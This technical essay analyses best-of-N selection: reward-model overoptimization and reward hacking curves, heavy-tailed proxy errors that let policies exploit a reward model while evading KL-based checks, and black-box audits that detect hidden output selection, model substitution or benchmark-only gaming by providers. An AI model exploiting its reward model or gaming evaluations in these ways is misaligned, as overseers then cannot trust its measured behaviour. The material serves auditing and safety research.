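Suppose an observer saw only the score of 1069, knew that the model's true score was the average of the two scores, and assumed noise with a standard deviation of 11 points, as the published intervals suggest. That score would be at the 78th percentile, giving an estimate of N of about 4. The interval for N runs from below 1 to 15, so the estimate is consistent with the true value of 2, but also with no selection.

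For Meta's 27 variants, an observer would also need to know how much the variants differ in quality. Suppose the winner scores 42 points above the average variant, as in the example above, and the observer knows that average. The table shows the implied N for different assumed standard deviations of the scores.

| Assumed standard deviation | Implied N (1/p) |
|---|---|
| 6.3 points (noise only) | 50 billion |
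| 15 points | 380 |
| 21 points (the value used to create the example) | 44 |
| 30 points | 12 |

Even with the right standard deviation, the 95% interval runs from 1 to 160.

There is very little evidence about this spread. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097. After allowing for noise, that gap suggests a standard deviation of about 24 points in true quality, so their illustrative 20 is plausible. But two versions from one company are weak evidence about 27 from another. Asking the anonymous models who made them gave a far better count of versions than any calculation from the winning score could have.

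## Reward-model overoptimization: what an implied N can and cannot tell

An observer can use an implied N on a reward model's score to estimate roughly how hard someone selected on that score, but not to judge whether the answers got better, because the score (the proxy reward) only approximates what people want (the gold reward). As N grows, the winner's proxy reward keeps rising, while its gold reward may rise, level off or, with overoptimization, fall. To judge quality from an implied N, the observer needs a curve of gold reward against N.

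### The gold-reward curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), reports the first careful measurements of such curves. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They took 100,000 pairs of answers, labeled the one with the higher gold score in each pair as better, and used 90% of the pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote answers, a proxy selected among them, and the researchers recorded the gold scores of the selected answers.

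Best-of-N sampling suits this kind of experiment because, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out, it performs reliably and is easy to analyse. Its KL divergence from the base model follows from N alone. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and fit the gold reward R with two curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

They found both forms by trial and error rather than from a theory. For best-of-N, they chose the form after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions by running the experiment up to N = 60,000. Gold scores are in standard deviations from the mean score of the unselected answers.

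The peak of the best-of-N curve is easy to find. The slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β)

The gold reward at its peak is α²/(4β). The reward falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the same derivation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

The two coefficients are easier to interpret if the scores are normal. The best of N normal draws averages about 1.3d standard deviations above the mean, for any N from 2 to 10,000. If the gold and proxy scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the winner's gold score therefore averages about 1.3ρd. This increases linearly with d, so an α of 1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, and β measures how far the proxy falls short of this linear case. Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients similarly, attributing the shortfall in α to ordinary noise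 in the proxy and most of β to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores become less reliable.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less than expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

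### Placing a system on the curve

An observer can convert an implied N to KL divergence and use that to find the gold reward. Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients but don't print the values, so the table uses the round numbers α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 43 | 2.8 | 1.67 | 0.83 (peak) |
| 98 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
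| 367 | 4.9 | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

A single output at the 99th percentile gives a 95% interval for N of 2.5 to 367, which corresponds to KL divergences from 0.3 to 4.9 nats. The true reward peaks within that range, so the observer can't tell whether more selection would raise or lower it.

Fifty outputs with the same average T = −ln u give an estimated N of 98, with an interval from 74 to 129. The whole interval is past the peak in gold reward, so the system is drawing too many candidates. But the gold reward is only 0.01 to 0.03 below its maximum, because the curve is nearly flat there. The main harm from drawing twice the optimal number of candidates is wasted computation.

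This conclusion also depends on knowing the coefficients precisely. The peak's KL divergence is (α/2β)², and N grows exponentially with it. If β is 10% lower than the observer thinks, the peak moves from N = 43 to N = 83, and if β is 10% higher, it moves to 26. An N of 83 is inside the interval from fifty outputs, so with a 10% error in β the observer could no longer conclude that the system is past its peak. Collecting more outputs wouldn't reduce this error. The observer would need gold scores for that particular reward model at several values of N, which an outsider rarely has.

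The curve also describes an average over many prompts, so knowing N exactly would help little in judging the quality of any one answer. Gao and colleagues list the answers that a small proxy selected for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy score never fell as N increased, but the gold score was −0.52 for a single draw, 0.48 for the best of ten ("A sponge"), −0.34 for the best of 100 (an answer about a tornado), and 0.55, the highest of all, for the best of 30,000 (an answer about a pothole).

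KL divergence is a poor guide to where a system trained by reinforcement learning sits on the curve. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N sampling for the same change in gold reward, and they conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare different methods. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) likewise notes that two selection rules with equal KL can produce different gains. The proxy score works better. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. An implied N from proxy percentiles is therefore more useful here than one from KL, as long as the observer treats it as an effective N.

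### Selecting on one score and observing another

So far the observer has had the same proxy score as the developer. But an outsider often has only an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings, while the developer selected on a private reward model.

Suppose proxy and gold scores are both normal, with a correlation of 0.5. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, but only half that, 1.25, on gold. The best of six answers selected directly on gold would average 1.27. Someone who estimates N from gold scores alone will therefore get about six when the true N is 100.

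| Candidates drawn, selecting on the proxy | Winner's average gold score | N that gives this average when selecting on gold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | between 2 and 3 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 23 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates drawn only about doubles the number apparent from gold scores, so estimating the actual number from those scores magnifies errors. With fifty outputs, the average gold score has a standard error of 0.13, which gives a 95% interval of about 28 to 450 candidates. The proxy scores of the same outputs would give 74 to 129. An error in the correlation can distort the estimate just as much, since the same average gold score implies about 700 candidates if the correlation is 0.4 and about 34 if it is 0.6.

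Other estimators give an N somewhat below six. The winners beat a fresh base answer on gold about 82% of the time, which implies an N between 4 and 5, and the average of T gives about 4. The estimators disagree because the winners' gold scores are more spread out than those of any true best-of-N sampler. The standard deviation of T is about 1.4 times its mean, whereas selection on gold itself would make the two equal. Such a ratio suggests that the selection was on some other score, but mixtures of different Ns and shared outlines can produce it too.

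All this depends on the scores being jointly normal. In the distribution that Johnson used for this problem in 1980, the best of 1,000 hardly differs from the best of 100 on the observed score. How much of the selection carries over to the gold score depends on how good the answers with the very highest proxy scores are, not just on the correlation.

### What a gap between the two estimates means

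An auditor who has both scores can estimate N from each. If the proxy ranked answers exactly as the gold score does, the two estimates would agree apart from sampling error. A proxy estimate of 100 and a gold estimate of 6 mean that much of the selection was for something other than quality, most likely the proxy's own errors. The proxy score then overstates how good the answers are, which is the beginning of overoptimization. But the gold reward hasn't necessarily fallen. In the table above, it keeps rising up to 10,000 candidates, even as the gap between the two scores widens.

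The auditor therefore needs to know how large a gap to expect between the proxy and gold estimates. The auditor can score the unselected reference samples on both proxy and gold, then use the correlation between the scores to predict the gold estimate. If the selected outputs do clearly worse than predicted, the proxy is probably less reliable among its top scores than elsewhere. A gold estimate below 1, meaning that the outputs lose to fresh base answers more than half the time, is stronger evidence. Selecting on gold can't make answers worse, so either the proxy is misleading among its top scores or the answers came from a worse model.

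Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this comparison into an exact formula. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of answers at proxy percentile u. The winner's percentile has density N·u^(N−1), so the average gold reward of the best of N is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, with u from 0 to 1

If Q never falls as u increases, V never falls as N increases, so best-of-N sampling can make answers worse only if Q falls somewhere. V also has no more turning points than Q. The higher the u at which Q starts to fall, the larger N must be before the fall matters. If only the top 0.1% of answers are affected, ten candidates will hardly ever include one, but the best of 1,000 will usually be one of them.

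Gui and colleagues used this to examine a reward model called Tulu on 500 competition mathematics problems. The top 1% of answers by its score were 5.4 percentage points more likely than average to be correct when the model was given both question and answer, but 3.1 points less likely when it was given only the answer. Removing the question also lowered the best N from 64 to 4, and accuracy at N = 256 was 6 points below the peak.

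A gap can have causes that have nothing to do with the proxy's flaws.

- **A noisy gold score.** If a single human rating has a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, then even perfect selection of the best of 100 will look like the best of about 16. Averaging several ratings of each answer reduces this effect, and rating some answers twice shows how large it is.
- **A third score.** The developer may have selected for safety, brevity or some mixture of goals. Both estimates can then be below the real number of candidates, by different amounts.
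- **A different generator.** A new model may write in a style that scores well on the proxy without being better, or its answers may be worse in ways the proxy misses. Either would produce a gap with no selection at all.
- **A gold score with a ceiling.** If many base answers already have the top score, the gold estimate can't go far above 1, however good the selection.

An auditor with access to the base model can test whether the outputs came from a different generator by drawing N fresh answers, selecting the one with the highest proxy score and checking its gold score. If this reproduces the gap, selection on the proxy can explain the gap without a different generator.

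### When the highest scores come from errors

Whether Q starts to fall depends on the errors in the proxy. Suppose each proxy score is the gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward has an upper limit. A very high proxy score could then come from an excellent answer with a large error, or from a poor answer with an even larger one. Gui and colleagues show that whether Q falls depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

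With normal errors, the larger an error is, the less likely it is to be a unit larger still. A very high score is therefore unlikely to come from a poor answer, and the winner's gold reward approaches the maximum as scores rise. With exponential tails, the probability of an extra unit of error stays constant, so the gold reward levels off between the average and the maximum. If the tail is heavy, meaning that it thins out more slowly than any exponential, that probability rises as the error grows. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of the answer's quality, and the gold reward returns to the average of unselected answers. If it rose above that average first, there is a best N, and increasing N further lowers the gold reward.

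That return can be slow. Gui and colleagues simulated Student's t errors, which have heavier tails at fewer degrees of freedom. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, the gold reward had started to fall by N = 512 at every correlation they tried. With 30, it was still rising, though in theory it must eventually fall. Gold scores up to some N therefore can't rule out a decline at a larger N.

Normally distributed errors can also make selection fail, because their size may depend on the quality of the answer. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, they will also have the highest scores once N is large enough. In one of the simulations, the gold reward fell below that of a random answer. The proxy's overall accuracy was a poor sign of this problem, since in one failing case it still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

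*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, examines how heavy-tailed errors affect training with a KL penalty. The penalty is meant to stop a model from moving far enough from the base model to exploit its reward model. When errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach an arbitrarily high gold reward. But with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more gold reward than the base model.

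For example, suppose the base model's proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t above 1. A policy behaves like the base model 99.9% of the time, and otherwise returns an answer that scores above a million, which the base model does once in a trillion tries. The policy's average proxy reward is over 1,000, but its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.02 nats, because it so rarely behaves differently. Best-of-N sampling has the same divergence when N is about 1.2. The average gold reward has hardly changed, since 999 answers in 1,000 are ordinary.

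Estimates of N would almost always miss this policy. A sample of fifty outputs would contain an extreme answer only 5% of the time, and otherwise the implied N would be about 1. Best-of-N sampling can't behave this way, because it never makes an answer more than N times as likely as it was before selection. Heavy-tailed errors harm it more gradually, by returning the gold reward to its starting level.

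Data on real reward models are somewhat reassuring. If the errors were independent with a heavy tail, the proxy scores would have a heavy tail too, but Jacobson and colleagues found upper tails thinner than a normal distribution's. They had 960 answers per prompt, though, so their data provide little evidence about answers rarer than one in a thousand.

### Right and wrong answers competing for the top score

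Problems with right and wrong answers can be analyzed without assuming an independent error. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. As N grows, the success rate approaches 100% if the right answers have the heavier upper tail and zero if the wrong answers do. In a third, critical regime, neither tail dominates and the success rate settles in between. With normal scores, this happens only if both groups have exactly the same distribution, so it should be rare.

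Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. A reward model can meet this condition even if wrong answers are more likely than right ones to get the very highest scores. In that case, selection first helps and then hurts as the number of candidates grows. The reverse can also happen, with accuracy falling at first and recovering later.

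In this example, half of all answers are right. The right answers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The last column gives the N at which a perfect checker would reach the same success rate.

| N | Success rate | Equivalent N with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 65% (peak) | 1.5 |
| 100 | 45% | 0.9 |
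| 1,000 | 21% | 0.3 |

An auditor who knew these distributions and found an implied N of 100 on the proxy could conclude that the developer would have done better to return the first answer.

The changeover, the N beyond which wrong answers take over, is difficult to find for a real system because its formula has the square of the difference between the two standard deviations inside an exponential. Suppose the averages are again one point apart, and an auditor estimates standard deviations of 1 and 1.25 from 500 right and 500 wrong answers. The standard error of the difference is 0.05. Increasing the difference by that much lowers the changeover from 3,000 to about 260, and decreasing it by that much raises the changeover to about 270,000.

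*Tail Competition* also proposes a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are right. The rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher average as the right answers' scores. If the other distribution is wider, the rule calculates the changeover and stops drawing candidates once their number reaches that point. It never stops before 32 candidates, because the approximation is poor for small N.

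The experiments used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. *Tail Competition* gives detailed results for the stopping rule with RAMO, a reward model for which accuracy often fell as N grew. On problems where accuracy fell, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N sampling and drew far fewer candidates. It didn't improve accuracy on problems where more candidates kept helping. The rule can fail if the higher-scoring group contains the wrong answers or if the scores don't form two groups.

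An outside auditor could run the same calculation on reference samples and compare the changeover with the implied N. Because the changeover is so sensitive, I would trust the comparison only when the two differ by several orders of magnitude.

The evidence on how often real systems pass the changeover is mixed. *Tail Competition* argues that wrong answers often have the larger variance, so harmful selection may be common. But a larger variance shows only that accuracy should fall at some N, possibly far beyond any that developers use. Gui and colleagues looked for declines and found few. With four reward models and up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem, no average accuracy curve had a statistically supported decline, as long as the reward model was given both the question and the answer. In a larger public dataset covering several fields, the rare declines were all in code generation,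 but that dataset has only 32 answers per prompt, so it can't show declines at larger N. The two sets of findings are also compatible because Gui and colleagues average over prompts, and accuracy can fall on some problems while the average rises.

### Newer curves and how much selection they support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data for the proxy but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL divergence of K, they argue that the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly like

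√(min(ln M, K))

The K part agrees with the early rise of the 2022 curves. If gold rewards are normal, a policy can't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations of gold reward, which limits α to about 1.41. The M part is a limit on information, because comparisons can identify good answers only among those they cover. A limited set of normal draws also limits how good the best one is likely to be, so selection beyond what the data can support brings no further benefit.

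They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward. A linear function of √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, even when random noise had reversed a third of the preference labels. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Growth proportional to ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when its labels were noisy, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm.

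This is good evidence that extra data brings slowly diminishing returns, but it is less useful for judging an implied N. The fits describe the peaks but not the decline after them, and the theory leaves the best N very uncertain because it depends on p, the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, which nobody has measured. If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the upper bound on the gain stops rising at 8.7 nats, or N of about 16,000. Aouad and colleagues' lower bound stops rising at 2.0 nats, or N of about 20. The two bounds are fairly close in reward, but an auditor can't use them to determine whether N = 100 is too many.

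The shape of the curve is also less settled than the 2022 formulas suggest. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL increased, often before the model had seen all its training data once. The reinforcement-learning curve and the best-of-N form, a quadratic in d, both fitted these results well, and about equally so. An observer who chose the wrong one could therefore get a similar fit but a different forecast beyond the data.

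Measured KL values can also be hard to interpret. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares language models trained with judges of different sizes and finds that larger judges are associated with better results. It doesn't use its early KL curves as quantitative evidence because the earlier processing that produced the KL values couldn't be fully reconstructed.

Sriraman and Block judge methods by win rate and measure a reward model's error by how often it misranks two typical answers. They prove that if this error is small, best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be. An earlier analysis found best-of-N sampling suboptimal, but it measured average reward and required the reward model's numerical scores to be accurate.

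The choice of N matters even when a reward model ranks most pairs correctly. Suppose the model ranks every answer correctly except that it puts the worst 1% at the top. It misranks fewer than 2% of random pairs. Selecting its top-ranked answer from about ten candidates gives a win rate of 82% against the base model, but selecting from 100 gives only 37%, because the selected answer usually comes from the worst 1%. A developer who checked only pairwise accuracy would see no reason to stop at ten.

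Sriraman and Block also propose a version of best-of-N sampling with a penalty that prevents performance from falling as N grows. If developers adopt methods like this, the number of candidates will be an even weaker indicator of harm, because two systems could each draw 10,000 answers and only the one without the penalty would be overoptimized.

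## Auditing a deployed model for hidden selection

A company that sells access to a language model can draw several answers to each question and return the best without telling anyone. Customers get better answers, but anyone who judges the model by those answers will misjudge it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the provider draws four answers and returns a harmless one if there is one. Users then see a harmful answer about once in 10,000 questions, and a safety test run through the same service would measure that rate instead of the model's own. If the provider later drew only one answer to save money, the rate would go back to one in ten.

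An outside auditor can send prompts and read the answers but never sees the discarded candidates. The estimators for an implied N still apply. Unlike someone who finds a suspicious output by chance, the auditor can choose the prompts and collect as many outputs as the budget allows.

### The audit step by step

1. Choose prompts that look like ordinary traffic. For each one, draw B reference answers without selection, from the same model with the same system prompt, temperature and length limit.
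2. Send each prompt to the deployed system once.
3. Choose a score that the provider might plausibly have selected on, and score all the answers with it.
4. Rank each deployed answer among the references for its own prompt, breaking ties at random.
5. Test whether the ranks are uniform, as they would be if the deployed answers were single draws.
6. If the ranks are too high, estimate N from the average share of references that score higher, which should be 1/(N + 1).

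Suppose an auditor uses 100 prompts with 100 references each, and on average a third of the references score higher than the deployed answer. The estimate of N is then 2, with a standard error of about 0.2. If the deployed answers were single draws, half the references would score higher on average.

The hardest step is the first, getting reference outputs that were generated without selection. If the provider is hosting a model with public weights, the auditor can run a copy and draw any number of references. If the model is closed, the auditor may only be able to compare one channel with another, such as the developer's chat app with its programming interface (API). If both channels return the best of four outputs, the ranks are uniform and the auditor detects no selection. If the app returns the best of eight and the API the best of two, the auditor can estimate only the ratio between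 those numbers, which is 4.

The settings have to match too. A hidden system prompt that makes answers more polished would raise the ranks without any selection.

### How many queries the audit needs

Best-of-2 sampling is the hardest form of best-of-n selection to detect. It makes an answer at quantile u of the null distribution, where u runs from 0 to 1, 2u times as likely as a single draw does. The auditor can multiply these factors as answers arrive and report selection once the product reaches 100. Without selection, each factor averages 1, so by Ville's inequality the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

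With best-of-2 sampling, the logarithm of the product grows by an average of ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193 per query, which is the KL divergence for N = 2. The audit therefore takes about 24 queries on average to reach ln 100 = 4.61. An auditor who has to fix the number of queries in advance needs 46 to keep the chances of a false alarm and of missing the selection to at most 1% each.

This assumes an exactly known null, but a modest number of references is nearly as good. If j of a prompt's B references score below the deployed answer, the factor becomes

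2(j + 1)/(B + 2)

which still averages exactly 1 without selection. Nine references per prompt raise the average from 24 queries to about 30, and 100 references raise it to about 25.

Larger values of N are much easier to detect. With the right factors, best-of-10 takes about four queries and best-of-100 usually takes two. An auditor who doesn't know N can keep separate products for N = 2, 10 and 100 and use their average, which adds at most about six queries when N is 2.

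All these figures assume the auditor ranks answers by the same score the provider used for selection. If the auditor's score is only correlated with the provider's score, most of the evidence disappears. The table assumes jointly normal scores and best-of-2 sampling. Its last column is for an auditor who tries 1,000 scores, the best of which has the correlation shown.

| Correlation with the selecting score | Average queries, one score | Average queries, 1,000 scores tried |
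|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 54 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 278 |
| 0.3 | 320 | 790 |
| 0.1 | 2,900 | 7,200 |

For weak correlations, the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation. Stronger selection partly offsets this growth. At a correlation of 0.3, best-of-100 requires only about 16 queries.

An auditor who doesn't know the selecting score should try every public reward model, along with simple candidates such as length and the number of refusals, because rescoring the same answers requires no new queries. Testing 1,000 scores creates 1,000 chances of a false alarm, so the product for any one score must reach 100,000 instead of 100. If one of them is the selecting score, reaching this higher threshold takes ln 1,000/0.193, or about 36, more queries. The total is then 60 queries, compared with 320 for an auditor who relies on a single score that has a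 correlation of 0.3 with the selecting score.

A provider could make detection harder by selecting only some of the time. If one query in five gets the best of two answers, the audit takes about 690 queries, even with the right score. If those queries get the best of 100 answers instead, the audit takes only about 15.

### Testing whether ranks are uniform

Researchers have already built most of this procedure for a different purpose. Some companies host models with public weights and charge for access, and a dishonest one could save money by serving a cheaper model under the same name. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to detect this.

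The test sends 100 prompts from real conversations to the API and draws 100 reference answers per prompt from a local copy of the model. It ranks each API answer among its references and measures how far the 100 ranks are from uniform with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. Because each prompt is sent only once and looks like normal use, a provider has little chance of noticing the audit and switching to the real model.

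The score is log-rank. For each token (a word or word fragment) in the answer, the local model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the actual tokens' ranks. Zhu and colleagues chose this score from five candidates because it best separated the answers of different versions of a model.

They also considered providers who substitute the cheaper model on only a share of queries. The table gives the detection rate averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. It also gives results for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), an older test that compares two sets of texts character by character. Each test could use 100 API calls.

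| What the provider serves instead | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, compressed to 4 bits | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3B, compressed to 4 bits | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, compressed to 4 bits | 59% | 50% |
| The same three models, compressed to 8 bits | 5% to 13% | 4% to 16% |
| The right model with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 86% to 90% | 75% to 82% |

Both tests are nearly useless for detecting 8-bit compression, which changes a model's answers very little. On live services, the rank-based test flagged Llama in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another. That doesn't prove the providers were dishonest, since different serving software can also change the answers. MMD flagged Mistral in every trial at a third provider because each answer was missing a space at the start. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%, close to the 19% for the rank-based test.

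The test could detect hidden selection as well, but Zhu and colleagues didn't try it on best-of-N outputs. One of their theoretical results helps to predict how it would do. The number of queries needed is inversely proportional to

∫ (G(u) − u)² du, with u from 0 to 1

where G is the cumulative distribution of the ranks. For best-of-2 on the ranking score itself, G(u) is u² and the integral is 1/30. At a correlation of 0.3, it is about 0.0026, so the test needs about 13 times as many queries, the same ratio as between 24 and 320. With the standard 100 prompts, the test would almost always detect best-of-2 if the provider had selected on log-rank, but less than half the time at a correlation of 0.3.

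The second case is more realistic, because log-rank measures how predictable an answer is rather than how good it is. An auditor looking for selection should replace log-rank with reward-model scores. The auditor would also need longer answers, because Zhu and colleagues cut every answer off after 30 tokens, which is enough to recognise a model but too short for most judgements of quality.

Uneven ranks also have many possible causes. The same test can detect a change in temperature or other sampling settings, and a better model, or one trained to imitate best-of-N, would raise the ranks just as selection does. Comparing the standard deviation of T = −ln u with its mean can rule out some of these causes.

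For either use, the test also requires a trustworthy local copy of the model. Zhu and colleagues didn't try it against a provider that knows the method and reroutes the prompts most likely to reveal what it is doing.

### Why substitution tests can miss selection

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several ways to detect a substituted model and found weaknesses in all of them. Text classifiers trained on 10,000 answers per model to tell original models from compressed ones were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself usually reveals its family but not its size or compression. The MMD test worked on large models when every answer came from the compressed version. When only 20% did, its detection rate fell to about the 5% false-alarm rate.

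Benchmark scores hardly helped either. One 70-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% on a standard test of knowledge, and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

The strongest software method in the study compares log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token, which some APIs return. These change noticeably when the weights change, so an auditor could use them to confirm the model's identity. But the comparison would not detect best-of-N sampling or show how many answers the provider discarded, because every candidate comes from the right model and has the right log-probabilities.

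A provider who substitutes a cheaper model wants to save money on ordinary users, and Cai and colleagues describe how it might recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Selection, by contrast, costs extra money, so a provider who wants to look good would use it only on benchmark questions. The auditor should therefore estimate N separately for benchmark questions and ordinary requests. A large difference between the two estimates would be more suspicious than a moderate N on both.

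Cai and colleagues see the most promise in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can prove to an outsider which program and which weights they are running. In their test, using one lowered the throughput of a busy server by less than 3%. Such a proof could also cover selection, since the code that draws and compares candidates would be part of the program. The auditor would need to read that code and know that no program outside the protected area was choosing among the model's answers.

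### No published estimate of N for a deployed model

Neither of these studies estimates N, and no published study appears to do so for a deployed language model. The procedure above combines tested parts, but nobody seems to have tried all of it on a real service.

The closest work infers other hidden settings, such as the cutoffs that many systems use to exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) estimates k and p from outputs alone. It uses prompts for which many answers should be about equally likely, such as rolling a twenty-sided die, so the cutoff shows up after relatively few queries. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) recovers similar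 settings, including the temperature, by comparing the model's internal probabilities with those of the final outputs.

These settings are easier to infer than N because they act on single tokens and make some of them impossible. Best-of-N sampling changes the probabilities of whole answers without ruling any out, and the change depends on a score that the auditor may not know.

The dice prompts could still be useful as a control. A reward model should score a roll of 7 and a roll of 12 about the same, so best-of-N sampling should barely change the frequencies, but a different model, temperature or cutoff probably would. If the deployed system matches the references on dice rolls but scores higher on essays, selection becomes a more likely explanation.

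*Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, using a model's sampled answers to predict how much it would gain from best-of-N sampling.

### Watermarks, where the null is exactly known

Outsiders with the right key can reliably detect one kind of hidden selection, which is used in text watermarking. A text watermark is a statistical signal that a provider adds when generating text so that it can recognise the text later. Several watermarks select tokens using a secret score, and whoever runs the detector knows both that score and its null distribution.

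*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) analyses the Gumbel-max watermark, which Scott Aaronson proposed and OpenAI implemented internally. Before the model outputs each token, the watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to compute a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The watermark then chooses the token with the highest (ln U)/q, where q is the probability the model gives that token.

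The best-of-N law follows in four steps.

1. If U is uniform, −ln U is an exponential variable with mean 1, so −(ln U)/q is exponential with rate q.
2. The watermark chooses the token with the smallest −(ln U)/q. When several independent exponential variables compete to be smallest, each wins with probability proportional to its rate. The rates here are the token probabilities, which add up to 1, so a token with probability q wins exactly q of the time.
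3. The winning value is itself exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of all the rates, which is 1. This is true whichever token wins.
4. For the chosen token, −ln U is therefore q times an exponential variable with mean 1. It has mean q and rate 1/q, so

P(U ≤ r) = r^(1/q)

This is the law u^N with N = 1/q. When the model chooses a token that had a 1% probability, the token's secret number has the same distribution as the largest of 100 random numbers, although nobody drew 100 candidates. For a token that had a 50% probability, the distribution is that of the larger of two random numbers.

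Step 2 also shows that the watermark leaves each token's average probability over the secret numbers unchanged. A reader without the key would find no selection on quality, length or any other visible property.

If somebody without the key wrote the text, the secret numbers of its tokens are uniform, whatever the language, subject or quality. The detector therefore needs no reference samples and doesn't have to extrapolate a tail. If the model chose between two equally likely tokens each time, the best-of-2 calculation applies, and about 24 tokens are enough for detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. The wrong key gives a score that has zero correlation with the one the model used, so detection would fail however long the text was.

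The detector usually has no access to q, because it has neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. Aaronson's test adds up −ln(1 − U) over all the tokens. Since 1 − U is the tail probability, this is the same quantity as Yudkowsky's optimization power, in nats instead of bits. Li and colleagues find that Aaronson's test is not the most efficient one, just as averaging bits was an inefficient way to estimate N. They derive a better score for cases where the token probabilities are unknown.

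No score can detect selection from a token with a probability of nearly 1, because its effective N is also nearly 1. In about 5,000 predictions by ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, the most likely token had a probability above 0.999 about 19% of the time.

*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) applies sequential tests to this watermark on 700-token sequences. The running product for best-of-2 is a simple test of the same kind.

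### SynthID-Text, a tournament on secret scores

Google uses a watermark, SynthID-Text, that is even closer to best-of-N sampling. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each token by a knockout tournament. In the paper's small example, the system draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's usual probabilities, so the same token can appear more than once. Three secret functions each give every token a score of 0 or 1. In the first round, the system pairs the candidates and keeps the one in each pair with the higher score on the first function, breaking ties at random. The next round uses the second function, and the final uses the third.

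Each match is best-of-2 sampling on a score that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 0 only when both do, so it scores 1 three-quarters of the time. If both are the same token, the winner scores 1 only half the time, as it would without a watermark.

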